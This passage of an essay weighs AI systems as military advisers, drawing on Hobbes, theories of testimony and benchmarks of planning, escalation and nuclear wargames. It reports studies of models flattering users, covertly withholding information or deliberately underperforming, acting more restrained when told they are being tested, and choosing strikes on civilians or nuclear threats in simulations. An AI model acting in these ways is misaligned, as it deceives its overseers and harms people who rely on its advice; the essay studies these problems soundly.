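Hobbes also required a counsellor to show the consequences of an action by firm reasoning, as briefly as the evidence permits, without metaphors that stir the passions or inferences that rest only on examples or the authority of books. A language model can write briefly and plainly on request. However, a recommendation that follows the pattern of thousands of old staff papers comes close to relying on the authority of books, unless the system also works through the case at hand. When an officer asks why it recommended the northern beach, the system generates the explanation in the same way as it generated the recommendation, so the explanation may not describe what produced the choice. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Perry, an American Air Force officer who proposes treating language models as "junior lieutenants", calls their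 reasoning untraceable. An argument can be sound whatever its origin, so the officer who asked can still check the explanation against the tide tables.

Hobbes held that nobody is a good counsellor except in business that he has both practised and thought about at length. He made an exception for matters with infallible rules, such as the geometry of engines, where knowing the rule is better than any amount of experience. Some military questions come close to this exception, such as how much fuel a convoy burns at a given speed. But Hobbes would trust the most experienced adviser on whether the enemy's cabinet will give in after losing the port. He defined experience as memory of the consequences of similar actions. A language model's training text may cover more campaigns than any general could study, but it consists of other people's accounts, which they often wrote to defend what they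 had done, and the model has no experience of its own to compare them with.

Hobbes wrote that a counsellor on dealings with other states must also know the intelligence reports, letters and treaties, and that people without access to them can have no good counsel to offer. The same applies to software. A policy paper drafted on the unclassified GenAI.mil during a crisis will leave out the secret reports, however good the model is.

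Hobbes's last condition is that a ruler, given the same number of counsellors, should hear them one at a time rather than in an assembly. In an assembly some follow the most eloquent speaker, some are afraid to displease, and the ruler cannot stop each one to test his reasons. A commander can question an AI system in private for as long as she likes, but the system can also undo the separation between her human advisers. If the intelligence, logistics and plans sections all ask the same model the same question before writing their estimates, their three papers will agree partly because they share a source. Asking the model three times herself would help little, since every copy has the same errors from training. Following Hobbes's advice today would mean having each section write down its own judgment before it consults the system.

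### Evidence and assurance

A commander needs a reason to believe even good advisers. For example, a logistics colonel may tell a general that the port will reopen within ten days when she has no time to inspect the cranes herself.

One account treats the colonel's words as evidence. It grew out of the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1957 that telling people something means intending them to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it partly because they recognise the intention. On this account, the general can reason from the colonel's words as she would from any other sign. The colonel evidently believes that the port will reopen, and he is usually right about ports, so it probably will.

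Richard Moran thinks that this leaves out what the colonel has done. In Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), a speaker who tells someone something explicitly assumes responsibility for its truth, and thereby makes the words a reason to believe it. A review of his later book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Exchange of Words*, sets out the steps:

1. The speaker intends the hearer to gain a distinctive kind of reason to believe the statement.
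2. She intends him to recognise that she is freely taking responsibility for its truth, which gives him a right to complain if she cannot back it up.
3. She intends this recognition to help explain why he now has the reason.

The reviewer illustrates the difference with a man who gets up from the couch and walks to the fridge, obviously for another beer. His walk gives you evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If he tells you there is, he also makes himself responsible for your believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* takes a similar example from Immanuel Kant, in which someone packs a suitcase in front of you to make you think he is leaving. He deceives you but does not invite you to believe anything.

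In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) argues that telling someone something invites them to trust the speaker. Suppose a woman tells a man that it is noon. He slights her if he treats her words as no reason at all to think so, but not if he only overheard her telling somebody else, or if he doubts her watch rather than her. In Hinchman's view, the speaker also takes on part of the responsibility for the resulting belief, and she has culpably misled the hearer if she cannot give a reason when he asks for one.

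Staff papers are often read by people other than those they address, so it matters whether these readers can also rely on the assurance given. Some defenders of assurance, including Hinchman, hold that only the person addressed gets the special reason to believe the speaker. Moran extends it to anyone listening, because a bystander can also see that the speaker has exposed herself to complaint. The reviewer compares this to speed limits, which only the police can enforce but which give every driver a reason to expect others to slow down. On Moran's view, a minister who reads the colonel's estimate to the general may rely on it much as the general does, although only the general has the right to complain.

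If testimony is evidence, the commander can treat machine advice like an instrument reading. She needs to know how often such forecasts have been right in similar conditions, not what the system believes, and a machine with a good record could deserve more belief than a colonel with a poor one. If testimony is assurance, the machine's forecast lacks what matters most, which is someone answerable for it. If the port is still closed on day eleven, the colonel owes the general an answer, but the software, like the blockade adviser, has no such obligation. But she can ignore the software's output without slighting anyone, which ought to make machine advice easier to turn down than a colleague's.

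The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that all telling is fundamentally a matter of giving assurance. Small children tell us where their toys are without taking on the responsibility that assurance involves. People also hedge their assertions, whereas he thinks an assurance cannot be hedged. Much of the advice in a headquarters is hedged. An officer who gives the port a 70 per cent chance of reopening does not guarantee that it will reopen, but he may guarantee that he weighed the reports carefully and that 70 per cent is his honest estimate. A program can give the same number without that guarantee. But if the events to which it gave 70 per cent have happened about seven times in ten, that record may give the commander a better reason to believe the number than an officer's care could.

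The reviewer also points out that an assurance can be evidence, because people who expose themselves to complaint usually have good reasons for what they claim. The two accounts therefore disagree less about what a commander should believe than about her position if the belief turns out to be false.

Moran also argues that if speech were only evidence, we should distrust it, because speakers produce it on purpose to make us believe something. He compares it to a footprint, which loses its value as evidence once a detective learns that someone left it to make him believe something particular. The reviewer replies that this depends on why someone planted the evidence, since a person might leave a trail to help the detective. Developers also shape a language model's output on purpose, and whether that should lower a commander's confidence depends on whether they rewarded the model for accuracy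 or for pleasing its users.

### Whether language models can assert

To give an assurance, a speaker must at least be able to assert, which means presenting a statement as true. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that asserting requires output with a descriptive function, roughly the function of being true or informative, and a speaker that others can sanction. A model that has only learned to predict text lacks the descriptive function because its output needs only to be probable, but further training for correctness may supply it. This counts against Erskine and Miller's sweeping claim that language models are not built to seek the truth. The claim fits a basic model better than one that developers have rewarded for getting things right.

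Butlin and Viebahn think that even the improved models can't be sanctioned in the way assertion requires. Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that, on this view, sanctions require listeners to track a speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and the loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. Users can track a chatbot's errors, and developers can use that record to adjust it, but nothing is bad for a system that has no interests. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It still asserts nothing, even though it responds to its record. An AI adviser whose contractor retrains it after a bad forecast is far more complicated but in the same position.

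Williams and Bayne take these objections seriously but think that a flat denial leaves too much unexplained. Chatbots produce claims, questions, warnings and stories, and users treat a false sentence differently in a factual answer and in a story. Chatbots also defend, explain and withdraw their claims when challenged, though far from perfectly. Williams and Bayne cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those patterns made the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. This suggests that the models have something a little like beliefs. By contrast, studies of whether models can reason about other people's states of mind found the ability brittle.

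Williams and Bayne therefore propose a middle category, proto-assertion, and illustrate it with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She may not fully understand the word, and nobody would hold her to her answer as they would an adult, but she is on the way to asserting something. They argue that chatbots also have some of the features of an asserter, or have them only in part.

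"Proto-asserter" seems a fair description of an AI adviser, but a commander needs advice that someone can vouch for. A parent who had to know for certain where a toddler had been would ask the adult who took her. If an AI adviser is a proto-asserter like the toddler, the commander needs to find the person who can vouch for what it says.

Several philosophers treat the machine as speaking for the people behind it. In an example from Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but the request is his. Green and Michel apply the idea to a police department that lets an AI system issue traffic fines and endorses its messages in advance. Williams and Bayne see two difficulties. First, a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody in the father's position, since no one at the company had any view about the port. The second is a dilemma they take from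 Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who reads out a script is only a conduit, and advanced chatbots do more than that. But if the proxy chooses the words, it is making claims about what the principal thinks, which requires the abilities in dispute.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr gives another argument against the proxy view. He imagines a future household assistant that learns from its owner. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon, the maker, would owe him something if the device were defective, but a device meant to learn from its mistakes is not defective just because it makes one. Löhr concludes that the company is responsible for the product but not for most of what it tells its owner. Since nobody else is responsible for those statements either, he would rather broaden our notion of responsibility to include the chatbot than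 deny that it speaks.

His example depends on a product that keeps learning after it is sold. If a model's settings stay fixed until the contractor replaces it, the contractor has less of an excuse, and an armed force can write standards of accuracy into the contract. That would still be a promise about the product as a whole, not about the port. Even under a broader notion of responsibility, the general would have nobody new to question on day eleven.

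Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that users engage in make-believe, pretending that the chatbot is a speaker. Williams and Bayne object that this puts a language model in the same category as a pocket calculator, when the model is closer to a speaker in substance as well as appearance. On Mallory's view, people can still learn from the pretence, and he links chatbots to the study of scientific instruments. A commander could talk to an AI adviser as if it were an officer and still treat its answers as instrument readings.

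A headquarters can often avoid the dispute, because a human usually stands between the machine and the commander. If the colonel reads the forecast, checks it against the harbour reports and tells the general that the port will reopen, he has asserted it himself, whatever the software did. If he forwards the forecast unread under his own name, she will think she has his assurance when she has only the software's output. Officers could therefore mark in staff papers which judgments they have adopted as their own and which they have only passed on. This would not settle anyone's legal liability, but the general would know whom to ask.

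### Candour, dissent and resignation

Habgood-Coote, in *Thinking Together*, regards advising as collaborative deliberation, a form of joint practical thinking, and so as the kind of joint action that AI systems have trouble qualifying for. But even a human adviser who is not the commander's partner in this sense can give her more than the text of his advice. He has a stake in the result, since he may have to land on the beach he recommends or keep serving with people who lost friends there. He may also know her well. After two years with a general, a chief of staff may know that she underrates bad weather and that she says "interesting" once she has decided against an idea. An AI system with a record of her decisions could also pick up some of these habits, but whether it corrects for her weakness or caters to it depends on its training.

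Human advisers can also refuse to go along, though refusing has consequences for them. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff faced that choice in July 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson was deciding how far to reinforce South Vietnam. The chiefs wanted him to call up the reserves. On 22 July, General Wallace Greene, the commandant of the Marine Corps, told him that the war would take five years and 500,000 troops. Johnson settled on a smaller increase without the reserves, and on 27 July he asked his National Security Council whether they agreed. David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) describes Johnson stopping in front of General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who nodded although everyone in the room knew he objected.

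H. R. McMaster, an Army officer and historian, blames the chiefs as well as the civilians in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997). In his account, President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, misled the chiefs and kept them at a distance, while rivalry between the services stopped the chiefs from proposing a common alternative. A more charitable reading is that the chiefs had stated their views and then accepted the decision of the person entitled to make it. But General Harold K. Johnson, the Army's chief of staff, reportedly said years later that he should have resigned, and that he had stayed because he believed he could do more from inside.

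The President had Greene's numbers, which software could also have supplied, but the chairman did not shake his head and the head of the Army did not resign. Hardly anyone gives up a career over a small doubt, so a resignation shows how serious an objection is in a way that an estimate cannot. It also alerts outsiders, including legislators who may ask their own questions. An AI adviser loses nothing by printing a warning in capitals on every page, so a commander can learn little from its emphasis unless someone has measured how often such warnings prove justified. It also loses nothing by refusing a request, and the staff can send the same request to another company's model.

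Perry suggests that language models could act as devil's advocates in planning sessions, where rank, culture and inertia often drown out objections. He recalls the Kennedy administration's failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, a standard example of a group that agreed too readily. A model can raise an objection that no major would put to a general, without harming anyone's career. A nervous major might even find it easier to raise his own doubts by pointing to the model's output. However, a model that produces objections on request will produce them for good and bad plans alike, so someone still has to decide which ones are serious. More objections would not have changed much in July 1965, when the people in the room already knew what the chiefs thought.

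### Flattery and deception

An officer whose next promotion depends on a general's report has a reason to agree with her. Language models have no promotion to gain, but they also tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Training can cause this, because developers commonly adjust models to produce answers that people rate highly, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

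Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, measured how easily users can talk models out of their answers. They put mathematical and medical questions to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and then challenged the replies. The models changed their answers in about 58 per cent of cases, moving to a correct answer in about 44 per cent and to an incorrect one in about 15 per cent. The total is hard to interpret, because a good adviser should give up a wrong answer. The changes to incorrect answers are more worrying for a headquarters, especially since challenges that cited a source were the most likely to cause them. A model may therefore agree with a mistaken commander simply because she cites a document.

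*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with human advisers on questions about personal conduct. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a quarrel with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. A personal quarrel differs greatly from a war plan, and a commander's staff would also scrutinise the advice. But if senior officers share this preference for sycophantic answers, a commander's satisfaction with an AI adviser is poor evidence that its advice is good.

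Deception goes further than flattery because it hides something from the user. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested models in situations that gave them an opportunity and some reason to act covertly, such as by withholding relevant information or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13 per cent of cases and its smaller o4-mini in 8.7 per cent. The researchers then trained both models to reason about written rules against deception before acting, and the rates fell to 0.4 and 0.3 per cent. Part of the fall may be misleading, because the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour.

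These experiments used models that have since been replaced, and none took place in a military headquarters, so their percentages do not indicate how often Maven or ChatGPT Mil would mislead an officer. The experiments do show that an AI system can flatter and conceal even though it has no career to protect.

A machine's lack of ambition is still an advantage in some respects. It has no service to promote and no bad report to fear, so it would not repeat the rivalry that McMaster describes among the chiefs, unless its training material biased it toward one service's view of war. But ambition also does some good in a human staff. An officer who hopes to rise has to care whether people will believe him next year, which is part of what makes his advice valuable. This concern is also the part of a sanction that Butlin and Viebahn find missing in machines. A commander can often guess how an officer's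 ambitions bias his advice, and so discount an airman's enthusiasm for bombing, but she may have no idea how a model is biased.

A general can test whether an AI adviser favors her own ideas. Her staff can submit the same plan to the system a hundred times, half the time as her idea and half as a rival's, and compare the assessments. This test would hardly work on a colonel, who would recognize the plan the second time.

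## How well do AI systems reason about strategy?

A plan can be sound even when the strategy it serves is bad. An AI adviser may calculate to the hour when a blockading fleet will need fuel but be no help in judging whether the blockade will make the enemy yield or whether the aim is worth a war. Most studies test only one of these three abilities. Some test whether a system can plan within fixed limits of fuel, range and time, and others test whether it can predict what an opponent will do. A few test its judgment on whether to fight at all, which comes close to choosing the aims of a war.

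Researchers can score a plan on how well it meets its constraints and a forecast on how well it matches what the opponent did next. They have no known correct answer for whether a war was worth starting, so studies of that decision measure other things, such as how consistent an AI system's answers are.

### Planning within fixed limits

In the Nellis sprint, held in September 2025 at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, software drafted courses of action in under a minute, while human planners typically took about 19 minutes. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the US Air Force's own account. Six companies and one in-house team supplied the software, and the planners came from the United States, Canada and Britain. The best system's plans scored 97 per cent for "viability and tactical validity", while only 48 per cent of the human planners' options counted as viable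 and valid.

These figures compare the best machine with people's overall performance. Henley gives no scores for the other six teams' software or for the best human planners, and does not say who rated the plans or whether the raters knew which ones came from a machine.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme behind the sprint, gave further caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The company with the best tool had standardised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could process them. The human planners had about 20 pages to read, one hour for the problems, and unfamiliar stand-ins for the classified networks they normally use. Most knew air operations, but the problems included protecting a drifting Navy ship and investigating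 a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also deliberately put the planners under stress.

People often forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the best tools retained all of it. Part of the gap came from having to remember under pressure, and a staff that already knew its own missiles and jammers would probably have narrowed it. But officers in a real war are also tired, rushed and facing unfamiliar problems, so software that reliably retains 20 pages of weapons data would still be useful. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out.

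An earlier sprint in the same series shows how much such scores can vary. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Some of the AI plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy* describes the software as about as accurate as humans. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. The later sprint did not fully test whether the tools still had trouble with weather, because its simulation could not include weather and organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand.

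Both sprints measured planning under fixed constraints. War on the Rocks defines a valid plan as one that could work given limits such as fuel and available forces. A plan to bomb a bridge can be valid even if destroying the bridge would bring a neutral country into the war, so a validity score can't show whether a plan is strategically sound.

### Stating the problem

Outside experiments, staff officers rarely receive a clearly defined problem. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what the problem is before drafting a course of action. Each of the ten invented crises came with ten to twelve documents, some unconfirmed or contradictory. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, and another language model graded the models' briefs against them.

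The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Together, the models met 58 per cent of the requirements they could answer from a single document, but only 33 per cent of those that required them to infer a judgment. In one scenario, American forces protect Cuban civilians while their headquarters prepares plans for regime change, which nobody has yet approved. A good brief recognises that the protection mission must be kept separate from the planning, or the mission will look like a pretext for invasion.

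About six in ten failures were omissions, which an officer would not have found by checking a brief for false sentences. The models did worst at identifying what the commander would need to know before deciding, meeting 31 per cent of the requirements for that task. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for coverage but made the fewest of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, about three per brief.

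No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so 62 per cent could be better or worse than a real staff would manage. Four planners who graded a sample agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the American military, although the results do little to promote it. MA-Bench comes closer to testing strategy than the Nellis sprint because it gives credit for judgments about legitimacy and risk. But it credits only judgments that its experts had already made, so a model would gain nothing by raising an important point they had all missed.

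Blair Wilcox called an AI adviser a partner in 2024 but is more cautious in a later article with Chase Metcalf. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a July 2025 wargame at the Army War College about operations in the Pacific. One team used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Donovan's first recommendation ignored limits on resources, but the plan looked sound and the team built on it. The players took 30 minutes to find the flaw, and even then one of them objected, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

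Here the AI system failed at planning within constraints, which the best Nellis tool did well. The difference may come from how the data was prepared or from the model, since GPT-4o was already more than a year old. Wilcox and Metcalf give no scores and call their evidence anecdotal. Their evidence is more useful for understanding how officers treat a plausible plan than for judging the limits of current software.

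### The first escalation studies

Much of the public worry about AI advice on war comes from two studies from 2024. In one, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as decision-makers for invented nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model showed a statistically significant initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons.

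Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed. Few studies of this kind have compared models with human experts.

Both studies measured how far models would escalate in a crisis, rather than whether escalating that far was wise. Their findings are now mainly of historical interest because companies have replaced the models several times.

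Later models show no steady trend toward or away from force. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave models geopolitical scenarios in which they could negotiate, match the opponent's move or escalate. The models escalated in one of more than 700 valid decisions, though they took somewhat more risk when the wording presented the situation as a loss. Six months later, a different experiment produced nuclear threats in every game.

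### Predicting an opponent

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, which made 21 games. In every turn, a model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and the opponent's intentions.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action.
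3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at once, so neither could simply react to the other. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

Payne gave each action a number that the models did not see. Nuclear signalling began at 125, tactical nuclear use at 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's action by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Each of these average errors is less than half the 325-point gap between the start of nuclear signalling and the start of tactical nuclear use.

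The forecasts were much less reliable when a deadline approached. In one 12-turn game, Claude had a large lead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. It forecast that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini warned in its written assessment that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might hide a real strike, but it still forecast only a threat, just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

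| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Claude and GPT-5.2 nearly swapped rankings in games with a deadline. Payne notes that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. With so few games, a couple of different results would also change the percentages considerably.

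The options included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, even when losing. Threats did not produce much restraint either. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

Of these studies, Payne's gives the strongest evidence on predicting an opponent, because it compares each forecast with what the opponent actually did. But every opponent was a language model, and a model that can anticipate GPT-5.2 may still misread a cabinet of frightened people who have rivals at home and soldiers in the field. The win rates are even weaker evidence of strategic skill. The rules reward territory and knockouts, so a model could win by threatening to destroy cities, even where the same strategy might have ruined the country a real government was trying to protect.

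### Whether to fight and how far to go

GPT-5.2 looks more restrained in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The researchers put questions based on 151 scenarios to eight models, asking each question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in between 8 and 22 per cent, depending on the model.

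These figures contradict Payne's less sharply than they seem to, because Payne counted games in which a model went nuclear at least once over many turns, whereas Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model in Payne's game also had an opponent to beat, which gave it a reason to escalate that a multiple-choice question does not provide.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often contradicted themselves. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A minister who asked one of these systems the same question twice could be advised to make a nuclear threat the first time and to use diplomacy the second. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

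The models' recommendations also varied with the country they advised. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, so the right answer may differ. They did not collect answers from human experts or treat any option as correct, so their study cannot show whether any recommendation was wise.

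Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, came closest to testing the choice of ends. He asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. The prompts varied five forecasts between low and high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost.

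The average willingness was 20.7. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3. (Alignment, in AI research, means that a system behaves as people intend and in keeping with their values.) The added sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the answers, from the probability of success for 17 of the 20 models to civilian victims for 12. This happened mainly because success and domestic support counted for less. There was only weak evidence that civilian harm counted for more.

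The prompt supplied the war's purpose and all the forecasts, so the models never had to work out what was worth fighting for. The scores also can't show whether 7 is a better answer than 20. But a government would want to know an adviser's priorities before hearing its view on war, and here the models' apparent priorities depended on one sentence that had nothing to do with the enemy. An armed force that told a model its values were being tested could see more restraint in the test than in a crisis.

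Models' choices are easier to score where the law forbids something outright. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. All three models broke this rule, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, against 0.90 for Gemini. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on. Drinkall's measure of simulated casualties rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

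Drinkall tested how models choose means under a legal constraint they could break. He did not test prediction or the choice of ends. His scoring can give a commander good grounds to reject a plan, but a plan that harms no civilians may still be foolish. He used older, publicly available models, so his rates do not apply directly to military versions in use at the end of 2026. The large difference between models is more likely to remain relevant. As he points out, a buyer who picks one model over another is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

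### Coup d'oeil and the search for explanations

Some scholars think that better scores would not settle the question, because command requires an ability that pattern-matching software cannot supply. They draw on Clausewitz's idea of coup d'oeil (French for "glance"), a commander's trained ability to grasp a situation at once.

Suppose the admiral is forty days into her blockade. Enemy tankers tested the patrol line every night for a month, but for the past three nights they have stayed in port. A staff officer reports that the blockade is working. The admiral sees on the chart that the tankers have also moved to berths far from the naval base. She suspects that the enemy is about to send out its warships and wants the tankers out of the way. She could give reasons if asked, but she saw the danger before she had put them into words.

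The admiral reached her conclusion by looking for an explanation that would make sense of several odd facts together. Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. It doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is true, and the tankers may have moved because of a storm. Two other kinds of inference are more familiar. Deduction derives what the premises guarantee, such as the day the ships will run out of fuel if they burn it at a known rate. Induction extends a pattern, such as expecting the tankers to stay in port tonight because they stayed there last night.

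Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue that command needs this kind of inference and that pattern-matching does not supply it. Wilcox and Metcalf make a similar case, which runs as follows:

1. War keeps producing situations that have no close precedent.
2. A commander in such a situation has to form a new explanation, because past cases will not supply one.
3. Generative AI only extends patterns in the data on which developers trained it.
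4. Such a system therefore cannot make command decisions, and this follows from its design.

They support the first step by citing the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions from the Korean War onward and found no meaningful pattern in them. If the third step is also right, more data of the same kind would not solve the problem.

Wilcox and Metcalf's own example comes from another exercise in July 2025, in which student strategists recommended an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the first recommendation from Donovan, the AI system. Afterwards the lead facilitator pointed out that nobody had considered Taiwan. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it, and Donovan had not raised it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the system could not reason abductively.

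The episode is weak evidence for that conclusion. The students, who are presumably capable of abduction, also missed Taiwan. A lack of precedent can't explain GPT-4o's omission, since its training text must have contained a great deal about Taiwan and China. And the facilitator noticed the gap by recognising a pattern, having seen earlier classes leave Taiwan out once it had faded from the news.

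### Boyd's orientation

James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, bases his objection on the work of John Boyd, an American military theorist who described decision-making as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop). Military writers often use the loop to argue that whoever completes it faster will win, and software that drafts plans in seconds seems to offer that speed.

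Johnson thinks this misreads Boyd, who put most weight on orientation, which is how people make sense of what they observe. Orientation depends on inheritance, culture, previous experience and unfolding events, and it also determines what people notice. In the blockade, software might log the tankers' new berths within seconds, but the log would not help the admiral unless someone saw why it mattered. On this view, an AI system can speed up a commander's observations without improving her orientation, and a faster cycle would then only lead her to make the same mistake sooner.

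Johnson gives several reasons why machines orient badly. Their predictions get worse where data is scarce or unreliable, and there is hardly any data on nuclear war. An enemy reacts to what one does and, unlike an opponent in a board game, often tries to change the rules. Algorithms also cannot encode everything people care about, such as mercy, courage and compassion. Johnson argues that these limits make human judgment more important as AI spreads. He adds that confining AI to tactical tasks will not keep it from influencing strategy, because a small tactical action can have large political effects.

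Johnson concedes that human intuition produces biases and blind spots, though he thinks it still works well for quick decisions under stress. An admiral's experience can mislead her when a new enemy behaves differently from the last one. Johnson's article appeared in July 2022, before ChatGPT, and much of it concerns algorithms with fixed training data and narrow tasks. An AI adviser with access to current reports is less cut off from events than those systems were, although it can still use only the sources people have connected it to.

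### What recent performance answers

The claim that AI systems cannot explain new situations at all is the one most open to challenge from recent results. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues wrote scenarios whose text had never been on the public internet, and the models still met a third of the requirements that called for inference. Payne's models offered explanations of their opponents' behaviour, such as a bluff that might conceal a real attack. Coup d'oeil is itself a trained ability, so a commander's insight must also depend partly on patterns she has learned.

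Defenders of the objection can reply, perhaps correctly, that the models only recombined patterns from their training. But if every successful explanation counts as pattern-matching, a commander can no longer use the objection to predict which tasks machines will fail at, or to decide which work to keep for her staff.

The scores better support a weaker version of the objection, which concerns how well machines do this rather than whether they can. Inferred judgments were the models' worst category in MA-Bench, even though the benchmark's experts had thought of them all beforehand. In Payne's games, Gemini produced the right explanation and then made a forecast that did not fit it. This counts against its judgment, because an officer with coup d'oeil must also act on what he sees.

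Johnson's point about an enemy who reacts also remains partly valid. Payne's models tracked their opponents' habits and usually predicted their behavior fairly well, which is evidence against the idea that software can deal only with a passive world. Their predictions failed when an opponent broke its habits, but people often fail in the same way.

Data on great wars and nuclear crises are scarce, and better models do not change that. Human commanders lack this experience too, so the shortage does not by itself favour them. Developers could add simulated data, as Johnson expects, but these may be misleading. A system that learned about nuclear crises from Payne's 21 games would have no example of a leader making a concession. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

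The scores do not measure how well a model answers Johnson's questions about ends. He asks which interests justify the sacrifice of soldiers' lives, and when a state should seek peace rather than escalate. A model that drafted flawless plans and predicted every enemy move would still not have shown that it could answer these questions well, because people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about the answers. The answers also need to be stable, and Chupilkin's results do not suggest that they would be. If one sentence can change whether a model gives more weight to success or to civilian deaths, it is hard to say which priorities are the adviser's own.

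An armed force could test the rest of the objection more directly than any of these studies did. During a real crisis, it could ask its AI adviser and its officers to write down separately what the enemy is trying to do, what the enemy will do next and what evidence would prove them wrong. It could seal the answers and compare them with events a year later. This test would include problems nobody had prepared for the software and human opponents who might concede.

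## When should a commander defer to a machine's advice?

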